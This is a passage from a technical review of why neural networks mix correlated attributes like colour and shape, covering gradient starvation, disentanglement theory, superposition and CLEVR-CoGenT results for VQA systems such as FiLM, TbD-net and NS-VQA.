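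Early in training, the weights for the shortcut and for the correct rule both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of about $\sqrt d$. Later, the network classifies most examples by such a wide margin that they hardly affect the weights. The weights for the correct rule then grow more slowly, by a factor of roughly $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin.

The outcome can change if the share of conflicting examples doesn't shrink. In simulations with a large enough share, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that some neurons eventually learned the correct rule while others kept the shortcut. Such a network has two separate features and not one mixed feature. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, the correct feature grows at the rate

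$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This comes to about 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do. A small number of cyan cubes in the training data may therefore help, but only after long training.

### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature can also weaken the training signal for another. With cross-entropy, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer. In a task with two answers, $p$ starts near 0.5. If learning colour alone raises $p$ to 0.98, the example's influence falls from 0.5 to 0.02. Little training signal then remains for learning shape, even though the image still contains it.

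*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and applied the term to common features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

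$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making $i$ stronger leaves the network responding less to $j$. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when a small coupling links them, meaning that the same training examples involve both. The proof assumes cross-entropy loss, two classes and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It also relies on an approximation near the end of training.

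The theorem describes a different mechanism from the slow learning in the linear example. Cross-entropy couples the directions a model learns, so strengthening one can weaken the training signal for another. This does not happen in a linear model trained with squared error, which learns each eigenvector's direction independently.

To test the explanation, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which removes the coupling in their equations. The task was to distinguish coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test examples. The network scored 23.7% on the test with ordinary training and 68.4% with the new penalty, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The penalised network had still learned colour, but its predictions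 from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them.

The low score of ordinary training is not clear evidence of starvation. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time, less often than colour did. Even a classifier that used shape and colour optimally on the training data would follow colour whenever the two disagreed. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test data to choose every method's settings, and they present the result as a demonstration that the penalty can control which features the network learns.

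*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more direct way to make a network learn features beyond its first ones. After each round of training, the method identifies the strongest directions in the network's weights and prevents the next round from using them. In a difficult test case, the network then learned more complex features from the same data. This supports the view that the information was available but ordinary training had not learned it.

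Some assumptions in the proof make it hard to apply to a VQA network. The proof assumes an extremely wide network, whose output is a linear function of its weights and whose internal features barely change during training. It can therefore explain why a network underuses a feature, but not how the network forms a new, mixed feature. Most current VQA models also start from a pretrained vision encoder, which may already represent shape well.

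The theories of simplicity bias and gradient starvation also assume a single task, whereas a VQA network answers questions about colour and shape from the same images. Training on both kinds of question encourages the network to represent both attributes in detail, but how strongly depends on the correlation between them. If half of the eight CLEVR colours occurred only on cubes and the other half only on cylinders, the network would need to represent colour, because shape alone would not determine it. Colour would determine shape, however, so the network could answer every question without a feature for shape.

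### Independent codes for dependent attributes

Träuble and colleagues prove that requiring the parts of a representation to be statistically independent can cause mixed features rather than prevent them. They consider generative models, which learn to produce images like those in the training data from a few internal numbers $z$. The model draws each number independently, so their distribution is $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. The true attributes $c$ are correlated, so their distribution $p^*(c)$ is not a product of this kind.

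The proposition also assumes that a smooth, reversible function turns the attributes into the model's numbers, and the attributes' distribution into $p(z)$. Träuble and colleagues call a representation disentangled if each number depends on exactly one attribute. Formally, the matrix of the function's derivatives must be diagonal, apart from the order of its rows. Under these assumptions, the model can match the true distribution of images if and only if its representation is entangled.

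Suppose that one number controlled only colour and another only shape. Because the model chooses the numbers independently, it would generate rare or missing combinations, such as cyan cubes, more often than they occur in the data. To avoid this, it has to make at least one number affect both colour and shape.

Two attributes with a normal distribution and a correlation of 0.8 make a simple example. The numbers

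$$z_1 = c_1, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c_2 - 0.8\,c_1}{0.6}$$

are independent, but $z_2$ depends on both attributes. No information is missing, as $c_2$ equals $0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2$. The trained networks of Träuble and colleagues had a similar arrangement.

The proposition does not apply directly to most VQA networks, because they are trained to answer questions rather than generate images, and their internal variables are not required to be independent. It also assumes attributes that vary continuously, such as size, rather than ones limited to a few discrete values, such as a fixed set of colours or shapes. Even for generative models, it describes the optimal solution, which training may not reach.

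Labels for every attribute do not solve the problem either. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, consider a representation with one part, $z_1$, for attribute $s_1$ and another, $z_2$, for $s_2$. They prove that if $I(s_1; s_2) > 0$, then requiring $I(z_1; z_2) = 0$ means that

$$I(z_k; s_k) < H(s_k)$$

for at least one of the attributes. At least one part must therefore lose information about its own attribute. In the earlier example of a dataset where colour and shape share 0.28 bits, a part that fully determines colour and another that fully determines shape must themselves share at least 0.28 bits.

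Funke and colleagues also show that a mixed feature can be the best available predictor when the observations are noisy. Their example has two attributes with a correlation of 0.8 and a noisy measurement of each, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The best linear estimate of the first attribute on the training data is

$$\hat s_1 = 0.81\,x_1 + 0.14\,x_2.$$

The second measurement helps because it carries some information that noise has removed from the first. An estimate that uses both explains 91.9% of the variation on data like the training set, but 87.6% without the correlation. (The paper gives a noise variance of 0.01, but these figures correspond to 0.1, a tenth of the variance of each attribute.) A VQA network could similarly benefit from using colour to infer shape when an object is small or partly hidden, since the colour may be visible when the shape is not.

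Forcing the two parts to be independent gave worse results, explaining only 69.8% of the variation on the training distribution and 65.0% without the correlation. Funke and colleagues instead recommend conditional independence, which means that the two parts share no further information once the value of either attribute is known: $I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1) = 0$ and $I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_2) = 0$. In the linear example, this separates the measurements and explains 90.9% of the variation with and without the correlation. On the training distribution, this is one percentage point lower than without the constraint, so training only to minimise error does not favour it. The method requires labels for the attributes and a choice of which correlations to ignore.

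### Sharing a limited number of dimensions

Another possible cause of mixing is that a network has fewer dimensions than features to represent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. When most features were active at once, a network with two dimensions represented only the two most important of five features. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

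Such sharing causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. The simplest case has two features in one dimension, such as "cat" at $+1$ and "car" at $-1$. One ReLU unit can read positive values as cats and another can read negative values as cars, as long as cats and cars rarely occur together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) notes that such a decoder recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, but that the best linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained. How much information a layer appears to contain therefore depends on the decoder used to read it.

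Two features that often occur together would cancel out if they pointed in opposite directions. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features tended to take perpendicular directions, and opposite directions went to features that rarely occurred together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show when correlated features come to overlap instead. In their networks, each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ and a value $f_i$, and the reconstructed value is

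$$\hat f_i = \sigma\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function and $b_i$ is a constant. The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is interference from the others. If the features are unrelated, interference is noise that the network must filter out. If they are correlated, the interference can help, because the presence of one feature is evidence for the other.

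Suppose that all cyan objects are cylinders and all cylinders are cyan. A network can give "cyan" and "cylinder" the same direction in a single dimension, each with a length of about 0.71. Without the constant, the reconstructed value of "cylinder" is then

$$\hat f_{\text{cylinder}} = 0.5\,f_{\text{cylinder}} + 0.5\,f_{\text{cyan}}.$$

The reconstructed value is 1 for a cyan cylinder and 0 for a grey cube, so the reconstruction is perfect on the training data. For a cyan cube, the value is 0.5. The layer also produces identical activity for a cyan cube and a grey cylinder, so no later readout could distinguish them. Prieto and colleagues likewise note that interference no longer aligns with the signal when test data have different correlations.

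A tight bottleneck encourages a network to arrange features by their correlations because it doesn't have enough dimensions to keep them apart. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like those between months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that matched their correlations. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With 12, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

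Weight decay has a similar effect because overlapping directions need smaller weights. Filtering out the interference between $d$ features requires a sum of squared weights of about $d$. If the network can use correlations to reconstruct the features from $m$ dimensions, the sum is only $m$. In the cyan cylinder example, the sum is 1 instead of 2. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on data showing which of 10,000 common words appeared together in passages of text. Related words formed distinct clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, but adding weight decay brought the distinct clusters back.

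In the same networks, a feature can depend heavily on related features. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In real passages containing it, related words improved its reconstruction 81% of the time.

How much of this carries over to VQA is uncertain. The toy networks use the same weights for encoding and decoding and are trained only to reconstruct every feature, whereas a VQA network needs only the features that help it answer questions. CLEVR has just 15 attribute values, while the layers of a typical network have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Even with up to ten objects in a scene, a shortage of dimensions seems less likely to explain overlapping features for CLEVR than for photographs. Weight decay could still favour overlap in a wide layer.

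### The geometry that recombination requires

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) assume that a model recognises familiar attributes in new combinations and ask what its representation must look like. They keep the encoder fixed and train a linear readout for each attribute by gradient descent on cross-entropy, using only some of the possible attribute combinations.

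The theory sets three conditions on the readout. It must be able to give every combination of answers. After training on any permitted set of combinations, it must classify all the others correctly. It must also give the same probabilities whichever permitted set it trained on. For attributes with two values each, it can be proved that the representation must then be linearly factored, with each attribute adding its own vector. Changing one attribute must also move the representation at right angles to the movement caused by changing any other.

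The proof covers two kinds of training set for $k$ attributes. One contains any $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, which is one more than half of the total. The other contains $k+1$ combinations, a starting one and those that differ from it in a single attribute. With one colour attribute and one shape attribute, both kinds contain three of the four combinations. For example, a readout might train on grey cubes, grey cylinders and cyan cylinders, and then have to recognise a cyan cube.

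Conversely, under the same training conditions, this geometry is enough for the readout to succeed. The input $(s, 3c)$ from the linear example has this geometry, because changing shape and changing colour move it in perpendicular directions. Even so, the model fails when shape and colour are perfectly correlated, because the training data then contain only two of their four combinations. If the data include a third, the max-margin classifier uses shape alone and classifies the missing combination correctly.

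Uselis and colleagues measured how close several families of pretrained vision encoders come to this ideal. A sum of one vector per attribute value explained 40–60% of the variation in the relevant part of their representations, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The directions for different attributes were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09–0.12, where zero means a right angle. Encoders that were closer to being linearly factored also tended to recognise new combinations better. This correlation agrees with the theory but doesn't show that the geometry caused the better performance.

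The conditions are hard to meet, especially the requirement that the probabilities stay exactly the same whichever combinations are in the training set. The proof also takes the encoder as given, but a real encoder learns from data with its own correlations. The representation in the theory depends only on the image, so the result fits a vision encoder with a linear readout better than the later layers of a VQA model, where image and question mix. The theory describes an image by a single list of attribute values, so it does not cover how a model tracks which colour belongs to which shape when a scene contains several objects, as every CLEVR scene does.

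## Experiments with colour and shape in CLEVR

Johnson and colleagues released CLEVR with a direct test of whether models confuse colour with shape. The Compositional Generalization Test, or CLEVR-CoGenT, uses two versions of the dataset. In Condition A, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, cubes and cylinders swap palettes. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both conditions.

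Researchers train a network on Condition A and test it on new images from both conditions. The training set has as many images as ordinary CLEVR's, according to *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant* (2018). Every cube and cylinder in Condition B is a conflicting item, while the spheres are a control because their colours stay the same. A network that represents colour and shape separately should do equally well on both.

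### How far colour determines shape

Suppose the three shapes are equally common, and each shape's permitted colours are equally common. In Condition A, a grey object is then a cube with probability 2/3 and a sphere with probability 1/3. Knowing an object's colour reduces the uncertainty about its shape from 1.58 bits to 0.92, and knowing its shape reduces the uncertainty about its colour from 3 bits to 2.33. Both reductions equal the mutual information, 0.67 bits, which is 42% of the uncertainty about shape but only 22% of the uncertainty about colour.

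In Condition A, a network can tell cubes from cylinders by colour alone. Any object that isn't a sphere is a cube if it is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and a cylinder if it is red, green, purple or cyan. This rule makes no errors in Condition A, so the network never needs to distinguish a cube's outline from a cylinder's. In Condition B, the rule misclassifies every cube and every cylinder.

Shape, however, doesn't determine colour, and the spheres require the network to distinguish all eight colours. The training data therefore put much less pressure on a network to learn shape than to learn colour.

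### Accuracy in the two conditions

Four systems from 2016 to 2018 show how the scores changed. The oldest, the stacked attention network, applies attention to the image twice before it predicts an answer. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) tested it on CoGenT and introduced a second system, PG+EE (program generator and execution engine). PG+EE translates the question into a short program, such as "find the cubes, keep the large ones, report the colour", and then assembles a network from small modules, one for each step.

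Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, used a simpler design. One network reads the question and sets two numbers, $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$, for each feature map $F_c$ of the image network, where a feature map is a grid of activations covering the image. The FiLM layer then replaces the map with

$$\gamma_c F_c + \beta_c,$$

so the question can amplify a feature, switch it off or reverse its sign. The fourth system is TbD-net, a modular network that Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, built so that people could inspect its intermediate steps.

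The table gives each system's accuracy after training on Condition A only, with two simpler networks for comparison.

| System | Tested on A (%) | Tested on B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| Image and question, no attention | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Stacked attention | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| PG+EE | 96.6 | 73.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| TbD-net | 98.8 | 75.4 |

TbD-net's accuracy in Condition A was 98.8%, compared with 80.3% for the stacked attention network, but its accuracy in Condition B was less than seven points higher. The later systems made few errors in Condition A but still got about a quarter of the questions wrong once the palettes changed.

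The question-only network lost more than four points between the conditions although it received no images, so some of the loss doesn't come from visual features. On ordinary CLEVR, where colour and shape are unrelated, a network of the same kind scored 46.8%, so the palettes presumably make some questions in Condition A easier to guess. "What colour is the cube?" has only four possible answers there, and all four are wrong in Condition B. An overall CoGenT score therefore combines the effects of a language prior and any confusion in the visual features, without separating them.

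### The attention masks of TbD-net

TbD-net makes it possible to see which step of an answer goes wrong. It passes attention masks between most of its modules. A mask is a grid laid over the image, with a number between 0 and 1 in each cell that marks how strongly the network has selected that location. Given image features $F$ and a mask $m_{\text{in}}$ from the previous step, the module for cubes computes

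$$m_{\text{out}} = \sigma\big(g_{\text{cube}}(F \odot m_{\text{in}})\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the features at each location by the mask, $g_{\text{cube}}$ is a stack of three convolutional layers and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Each attribute value has its own module with its own weights.

For the question "What colour is the large cube?", the first module starts from a mask of ones and marks the large objects. The cube module narrows the selection to large cubes. A query module then extracts colour features from the selected region, and a classifier turns them into an answer. To combine two masks, the network takes the smaller value in each cell for "and" and the larger for "or".

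These masks are better evidence than attention maps calculated afterwards from a network's gradients. Mascharka and colleagues show that the gradient-based map for an early step can change when only a later step changes, for example from a question about colour to one about size. A mask in TbD-net is part of the computation, because the next module has to use it. On ordinary CLEVR scenes, the version they used for CoGenT marked the right objects with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.90.

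After training on Condition A, the network identified an object's shape correctly with probability 0.90 when the combination of shape and colour was familiar, and 0.22 when it was swapped. Its identification of colour hardly depended on shape, with corresponding probabilities of 0.91 and 0.84.

The masks for individual scenes match these averages. In one image, the cube module marked a grey cube and a blue cube but missed a cyan one, and put some attention on a brown cylinder. The module for "brown" marked both the brown sphere and the brown cylinder in that image, although it had never trained on a brown cylinder. Mascharka and colleagues conclude that the network entangled shape with colour but not colour with shape. The difference between 0.91 and 0.84 suggests that colour wasn't completely independent of shape.

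The cube module's mask is therefore an entangled feature, but we can't tell from the mask where the mixing began. The features $F$ may already have lost the difference between a cyan cube and a cyan cylinder, or they may still have contained a difference that the module didn't use.

### Why colour answers failed in the original experiment

In the first CoGenT experiments, Johnson and colleagues found that the stacked attention network's accuracy on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% in Condition A to 51% in Condition B. All their models answered colour questions about spheres about equally well in both conditions. They inferred that the models had learned strong biases about the colours of objects.

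That experiment doesn't show that accuracy fell more for colour than for shape, because its reported results cover colour and material but not shape. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) later broke down accuracy in Condition B by question type, including "same shape" questions, which ask whether two objects have the same shape. They tested FiLM; MAC, a network that answers through a series of attention steps; and several neural module networks (NMNs), which assemble modules as PG+EE does but were given the correct program for each question.

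| System | Shape (%) | Same shape (%) | Colour (%) | Size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 36 | 92 | 68 | 86 |
| FiLM | 36.2 | 97.0 | 65.5 | 85.4 |
| Tensor-NMN | 37 | 91 | 58 | 83.5 |
| Vector-NMN | 40 | 89 | 60 | 84.7 |
| Vector-NMN with separate image encoders | 52 | 79 | 67 | 89.5 |

Every system did worse on shape than on colour. If the three shapes are equally common as answers, a network that follows the palette rule should score 33.3% on shape questions, because it gets spheres right and cubes and cylinders wrong. The first four systems scored close to that.

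Random guessing would also give 33.3%, but unlike the palette rule, it would not explain the high scores on "same shape" questions. The rule calls every cube in Condition B a cylinder and every cylinder a cube, so two objects with the same shape still get the same label. If a network identifies cubes and cylinders correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it compares two such objects correctly with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A network that is nearly always wrong about their shapes therefore compares them well. If the networks identify every sphere correctly, FiLM's 36.2% implies that $p$ is about 0.04, which gives 92% for these comparisons. For the version of Vector-NMN with separate encoders, $p$ is about 0.28, which gives 60%. The observed scores are higher, partly because they include comparisons with spheres, but as predicted, the system that was best at naming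 shapes was the worst at comparing them.

This also helps to explain the errors on colour questions. Suppose that a scene from Condition B contains a cyan cube and a grey cylinder, and the question is "What colour is the cube?" A network that follows the palette rule selects the wrong object, the cylinder, reads its colour correctly and answers "grey". A network that finds the cube but lets its shape influence the colour might give the same answer for a different reason, since grey was one of the usual colours for cubes.

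The material questions give a rough estimate of how often the stacked attention network chose the wrong object. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell from 90% to 81%, even though material is unrelated to colour and shape in both conditions. If all of that loss came from choosing the wrong object, and the wrong object had the right material half the time, the network chose the wrong object on about 22% of the questions. On colour questions, where the wrong object would have the right colour about one time in eight, the same error rate would account for about 16 of the 34 points lost. The true share may be larger, because a question about an object's colour can't use that colour to identify the object, so it relies more on shape. Choosing the wrong object would account for about 24 of the 34 points FiLM lost on colour questions, according to a similar calculation that uses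 the size questions and assumes 99% accuracy in Condition A.

The wording of the question could explain much of the rest. The older stacked attention network uses question features in its final prediction, so the word "cube" can directly bias that prediction towards the four colours that cubes had in training. In TbD-net, the word selects a module and can influence the answer only through the mask. This design mostly prevents a language prior that links "cube" to certain colours from affecting the answer directly.

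*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* offers a different explanation. PG+EE did no better than stacked attention on questions about shape or colour, and the paper argues that a model that never sees red cubes has no incentive to learn that "red" refers to a colour and not a shape. This would be right if there were no spheres, but red spheres are common in Condition A, so "red" cannot simply mean "cylinder". The argument is much stronger for shape, since nothing in Condition A requires a network to distinguish "cylinder" from "not a sphere, and red, green, purple or cyan". Networks also tend to rely on the attribute that is easier to decode, which for CLEVR objects is probably colour.

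### Removing colour from the shape recogniser

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence about the direction of the confusion. Its system, NS-VQA, processes the image and the question separately, so the wording of the question cannot affect how the system recognises an object. One set of networks finds the objects in the image and lists the colour, shape, material, size and position of each. Another network translates the question into a program, which ordinary code then runs on the list.

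NS-VQA scored 99.8% in Condition A and 63.9% in Condition B, the largest drop among these systems. Yi and colleagues traced the drop to the attribute recogniser, which had learned to classify shape by colour. They trained a separate shape recogniser on grey-scale images from Condition A. With this one change, the system scored 99.6% in Condition A and 98.4% in Condition B, without any training on Condition B.

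The training images therefore contained enough information to learn shape properly, but the original recogniser had not used it. The system still identified colours with a network trained only on Condition A. Since it scored 98.4% overall, it can have made few colour errors on cyan cubes or brown cylinders, so almost all of the original fall in score came from using colour to judge shape.

Yi and colleagues then gave the system an image recogniser trained on ordinary CLEVR, but kept the question network trained on Condition A. The scores were 99.8% and 99.7%, so the question network was not at fault. This conclusion applies to NS-VQA, which processes images and questions separately. Networks such as FiLM combine the two at several layers, so errors can arise in more places.

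The grey-scale repair also depends on knowing which attribute interferes and being able to remove it from the input. That is easy for colour in rendered scenes, but if a network used shape to judge material, nobody could remove shape from the image and leave material intact.

### Arithmetic on FiLM's questions

Perez and colleagues found signs that FiLM had partly separated colour from shape. They say the network had learned that cubes are not cyan, and they tried to bypass this bias without retraining. Their method resembles the word-vector calculation in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen".

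Let $\theta(q)$ stand for all the values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that FiLM computes from question $q$. For "How many cyan cubes are there?", Perez and colleagues replaced the network's own values with

$$\theta(\text{cyan spheres}) + \theta(\text{brown cubes}) - \theta(\text{brown spheres}),$$

where each term comes from the same question about different objects. All three combinations occur in Condition A, and the spheres make the calculation possible because they are the only shape that appears in both palettes. With these values, the network counted cyan cubes correctly. In another example, it changed its answer about the material of a large blue cylinder from "rubber" to "metal", which was right.

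A program could construct suitable combinations for about a third of the questions in Condition B. Accuracy on those questions rose from 71.5% to 80.7%, which raised the overall score from 75.6% to 78.8%. In Condition A, the calculated values were almost identical to the network's own, and accuracy stayed the same.

The image network's weights did not change, so it must already have been able to answer some of the questions correctly when given better settings. Part of the fault therefore lay in how the question network handled unfamiliar pairs of words. If the question network had combined "cyan" and "cube" additively, its values would have matched the calculated ones, and the substitution would have made no difference.

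The separation was only partial, since the network still answered about a fifth of these questions incorrectly with the calculated values. Some of those errors may come from image features that mix shape with colour, and others from the approximation, because training had not encouraged the settings to combine by addition. The experiment doesn't show how many errors each caused.

### Fine-tuning on the swapped palettes

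Researchers have also studied the fault by fine-tuning the network on a little data from Condition B to see how quickly it adapts. Most used 3,000 images with 30,000 questions, but Yi and colleagues used 1,000 images with annotated objects and no questions. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning.

| System | Tested on A (%) | Tested on B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 75.7 | 75.8 |
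| PG+EE | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 80.8 | 96.9 |
| NS-VQA | 64.9 | 98.9 |
| TbD-net | 96.9 | 96.3 |

PG+EE needed only about 10,000 questions on 1,000 images to learn the new combinations, and FiLM matched its accuracy with a third of the data. The first stage of image processing in PG+EE is a network trained on photographs and then kept fixed. Because PG+EE reached 92.7% in Condition B without any change to that stage, the fixed features must have contained enough information to distinguish a cyan cube from a cyan cylinder. The fault was in the later layers, which misread those features and may themselves have contained entangled features.

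High accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't mean that a network has separated the attributes. Fine-tuning lowered NS-VQA's accuracy from 99.8% to 64.9% in Condition A and raised it from 63.9% to 98.9% in Condition B. The simplest explanation is that the network replaced the palette rule with the opposite rule. PG+EE and FiLM show the same pattern to a lesser degree. When Yi and colleagues instead fine-tuned NS-VQA on a mixture of 4,000 images from Condition A and 1,000 from Condition B, it scored at least 99% in both.

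TbD-net was the exception, and adapted to Condition B while losing less than two points in Condition A. After fine-tuning, its probability of identifying shape correctly had fallen from 0.90 to 0.77 for the combinations in Condition A and risen from 0.22 to 0.81 for those in Condition B. The probabilities for colour were then 0.90 and 0.86. Mascharka and colleagues say that fine-tuning corrected the entanglement, and the gap between the two sets of combinations almost disappeared. But the network had by then trained on cubes in all eight colours, so it could have learned the additional combinations without forming a general feature for cubes. A stricter test would be to fine-tune it on cubes in some of the new colours and test it on cubes in the others.

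It isn't clear why TbD-net retained its accuracy in Condition A when similar systems didn't. Its separate modules may have helped, but the length of fine-tuning and the step size also affect how much a network forgets. In *Transfer Learning in Visual and Relational Reasoning*, Jayram, Marois and colleagues (2019) found only a limited loss of accuracy in their own system, SAMNet, after one pass through 30,000 questions from Condition B. They conclude that both SAMNet and TbD-net had adapted to the two conditions but their representations were not fully disentangled.

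### Later systems and similar tests

Without fine-tuning, progress on Condition B was slow. Jayram and colleagues found that SAMNet and the three systems they compared it with, PG+EE, FiLM and TbD-net, all scored around 75%. A system that organises its reasoning around the question's grammatical structure did better, scoring 97.35% in Condition A and 83.50% in Condition B, according to *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018).

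D'Amario and colleagues tried to reduce the interference by changing the first trainable stage of Vector-NMN. They replaced the standard version's single image encoder with eight, each used for a group of operations, such as those that concern colour, shape or counting. Overall accuracy in Condition B rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, with gains of 12 points on shape questions and 7 on colour questions, but accuracy in Condition A fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. Some of the confusion therefore seems to arise when colour and shape share an encoder, but most of it remained. This is to be expected, because an encoder used only for shape can still learn the palette rule.

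In *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, Akyürek and Andreas (2022) changed the training data instead. Their method converts each image into a grid of discrete codes and finds which codes correspond to which words. It then creates new examples by swapping two words of the same type, together with their codes, throughout an existing example. Swapping "yellow" and "green", for instance, turns a yellow cube green and changes the question and answer to match. Condition A contains no green cubes.

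Akyürek and Andreas prove that such swaps always produce valid examples if the task depends only on the types of the symbols and on which ones have the same meaning. A one-way replacement can make an answer wrong. In their example, turning green objects yellow without turning the yellow ones green changes a count from one to two. Ordinary sequence models trained on the enlarged dataset achieved the best results on CoGenT at the time. This supports the view that the main obstacle was the missing combinations rather than the capacity of the networks. It doesn't show that networks can separate the attributes without those combinations, because the method supplies them. The method also needs codes that represent colour separately, so it has to solve part of the problem before training on the questions begins.

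FiLM did much better on a similar test. Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018), in *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, trained it to judge whether statements such as "There is a red square" were true of simple two-dimensional scenes. Six combinations, including red squares and blue circles, never appeared in training. FiLM scored 100% on familiar data and 99.9% on test data that included the withheld combinations. When every scene contained a single object, the test score was 87.2%. Kuhnle and colleagues suggest that without other objects to confuse with the target, training did less to make the network treat the attributes separately. They acknowledge that their test is easier than CoGenT, which withholds more colours from each shape. Only some of their test items contained a withheld combination, so FiLM may have failed on those items more often than the overall scores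 suggest.

All these results come from systems trained on restricted data between 2016 and 2022, and they provide little evidence about how well current multimodal models recognise coloured shapes. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj still describe CoGenT as a controlled test of generalisation to new combinations, but it is one only if the combinations are new to the model. A current model's training images probably include cubes in all eight CLEVR colours. The model could do well in Condition B because its training data included cyan cubes, whether or not it could have generalised to them from cyan spheres and brown cubes. Fine-tuning such a model on Condition A and then testing it on Condition B would instead show whether correlated training data can damage a distinction that the model already makes.

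## Experiments that vary the correlation

To measure how the damage depends on a correlation's strength, experimenters train many networks on versions of the same dataset that differ only in how often two attributes occur together, or in how many of their combinations appear. CoGenT isn't enough for this because its training data has one fixed correlation between colour and shape.

Most of these experiments use image classifiers, or networks that compress and reconstruct images, rather than VQA systems. Usually the image contains one object and there is no question. The results apply, with some caution, to the parts of a VQA system that extract attributes from an image and read them out, but not to language priors or to how a system keeps track of which colour belongs to which object. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and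 colleagues (2026) varied the training combinations in VQA itself, which makes it possible to check how well the other results carry over to VQA.

### Which of two attributes a network keeps

Hermann and Lampinen built the Trifeature dataset, in which each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. To correlate two attributes, they paired each value of one with a value of the other, such as triangles with red, and set the probability that a triangle would be red. At 0.1 the attributes are unrelated, and at 1 every triangle is red. They trained networks on 4,900 images at a time, then used linear probes to measure how accurately each attribute could be recovered from the networks.

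When colour and shape were perfectly correlated, training favoured colour. When shape and texture were perfectly correlated, it favoured shape, and in one layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, texture became harder to recover than before training. The same preferences appeared in ResNet-50, a deeper network. Before training, colour was already the easiest of the three attributes to recover from both networks, followed by shape and then texture, so for these images, probing the untrained network was enough to predict which attribute training would strengthen. TbD-net's errors on CoGenT fit this order, since colour interfered with its recognition of shape far more than shape interfered with its recognition of colour.

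In another experiment, one attribute determined the label, and a second matched it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Training generally left the second attribute as easy to decode as before or made it harder, by about the same amount at most correlation strengths. It became slightly easier to decode only at 0.9. Decodability is therefore a poor measure of how strongly two attributes were correlated in training.

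Hermann and Lampinen also found that an easy feature can displace a more reliable one, though this result comes from lists of 32 ones and zeros rather than images. Half of each list carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can read. The other half carried a hard feature, which requires a hidden layer because no input is informative alone. They trained a five-layer network on 256 of these lists. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

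If the two features make independent errors, they disagree on 26% of the examples, and the hard one is right on 69% of those. The best rule would ignore the easy feature. The network could learn the hard feature, since it did so when the easy one was less reliable. But once it relied on the easy feature, linear probes could not reliably recover the hard one, and nonlinear probes did little better.

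### Predictivity and availability

That experiment left it vague what makes a feature "easy". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work had often confused. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it gives the right label on its own. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

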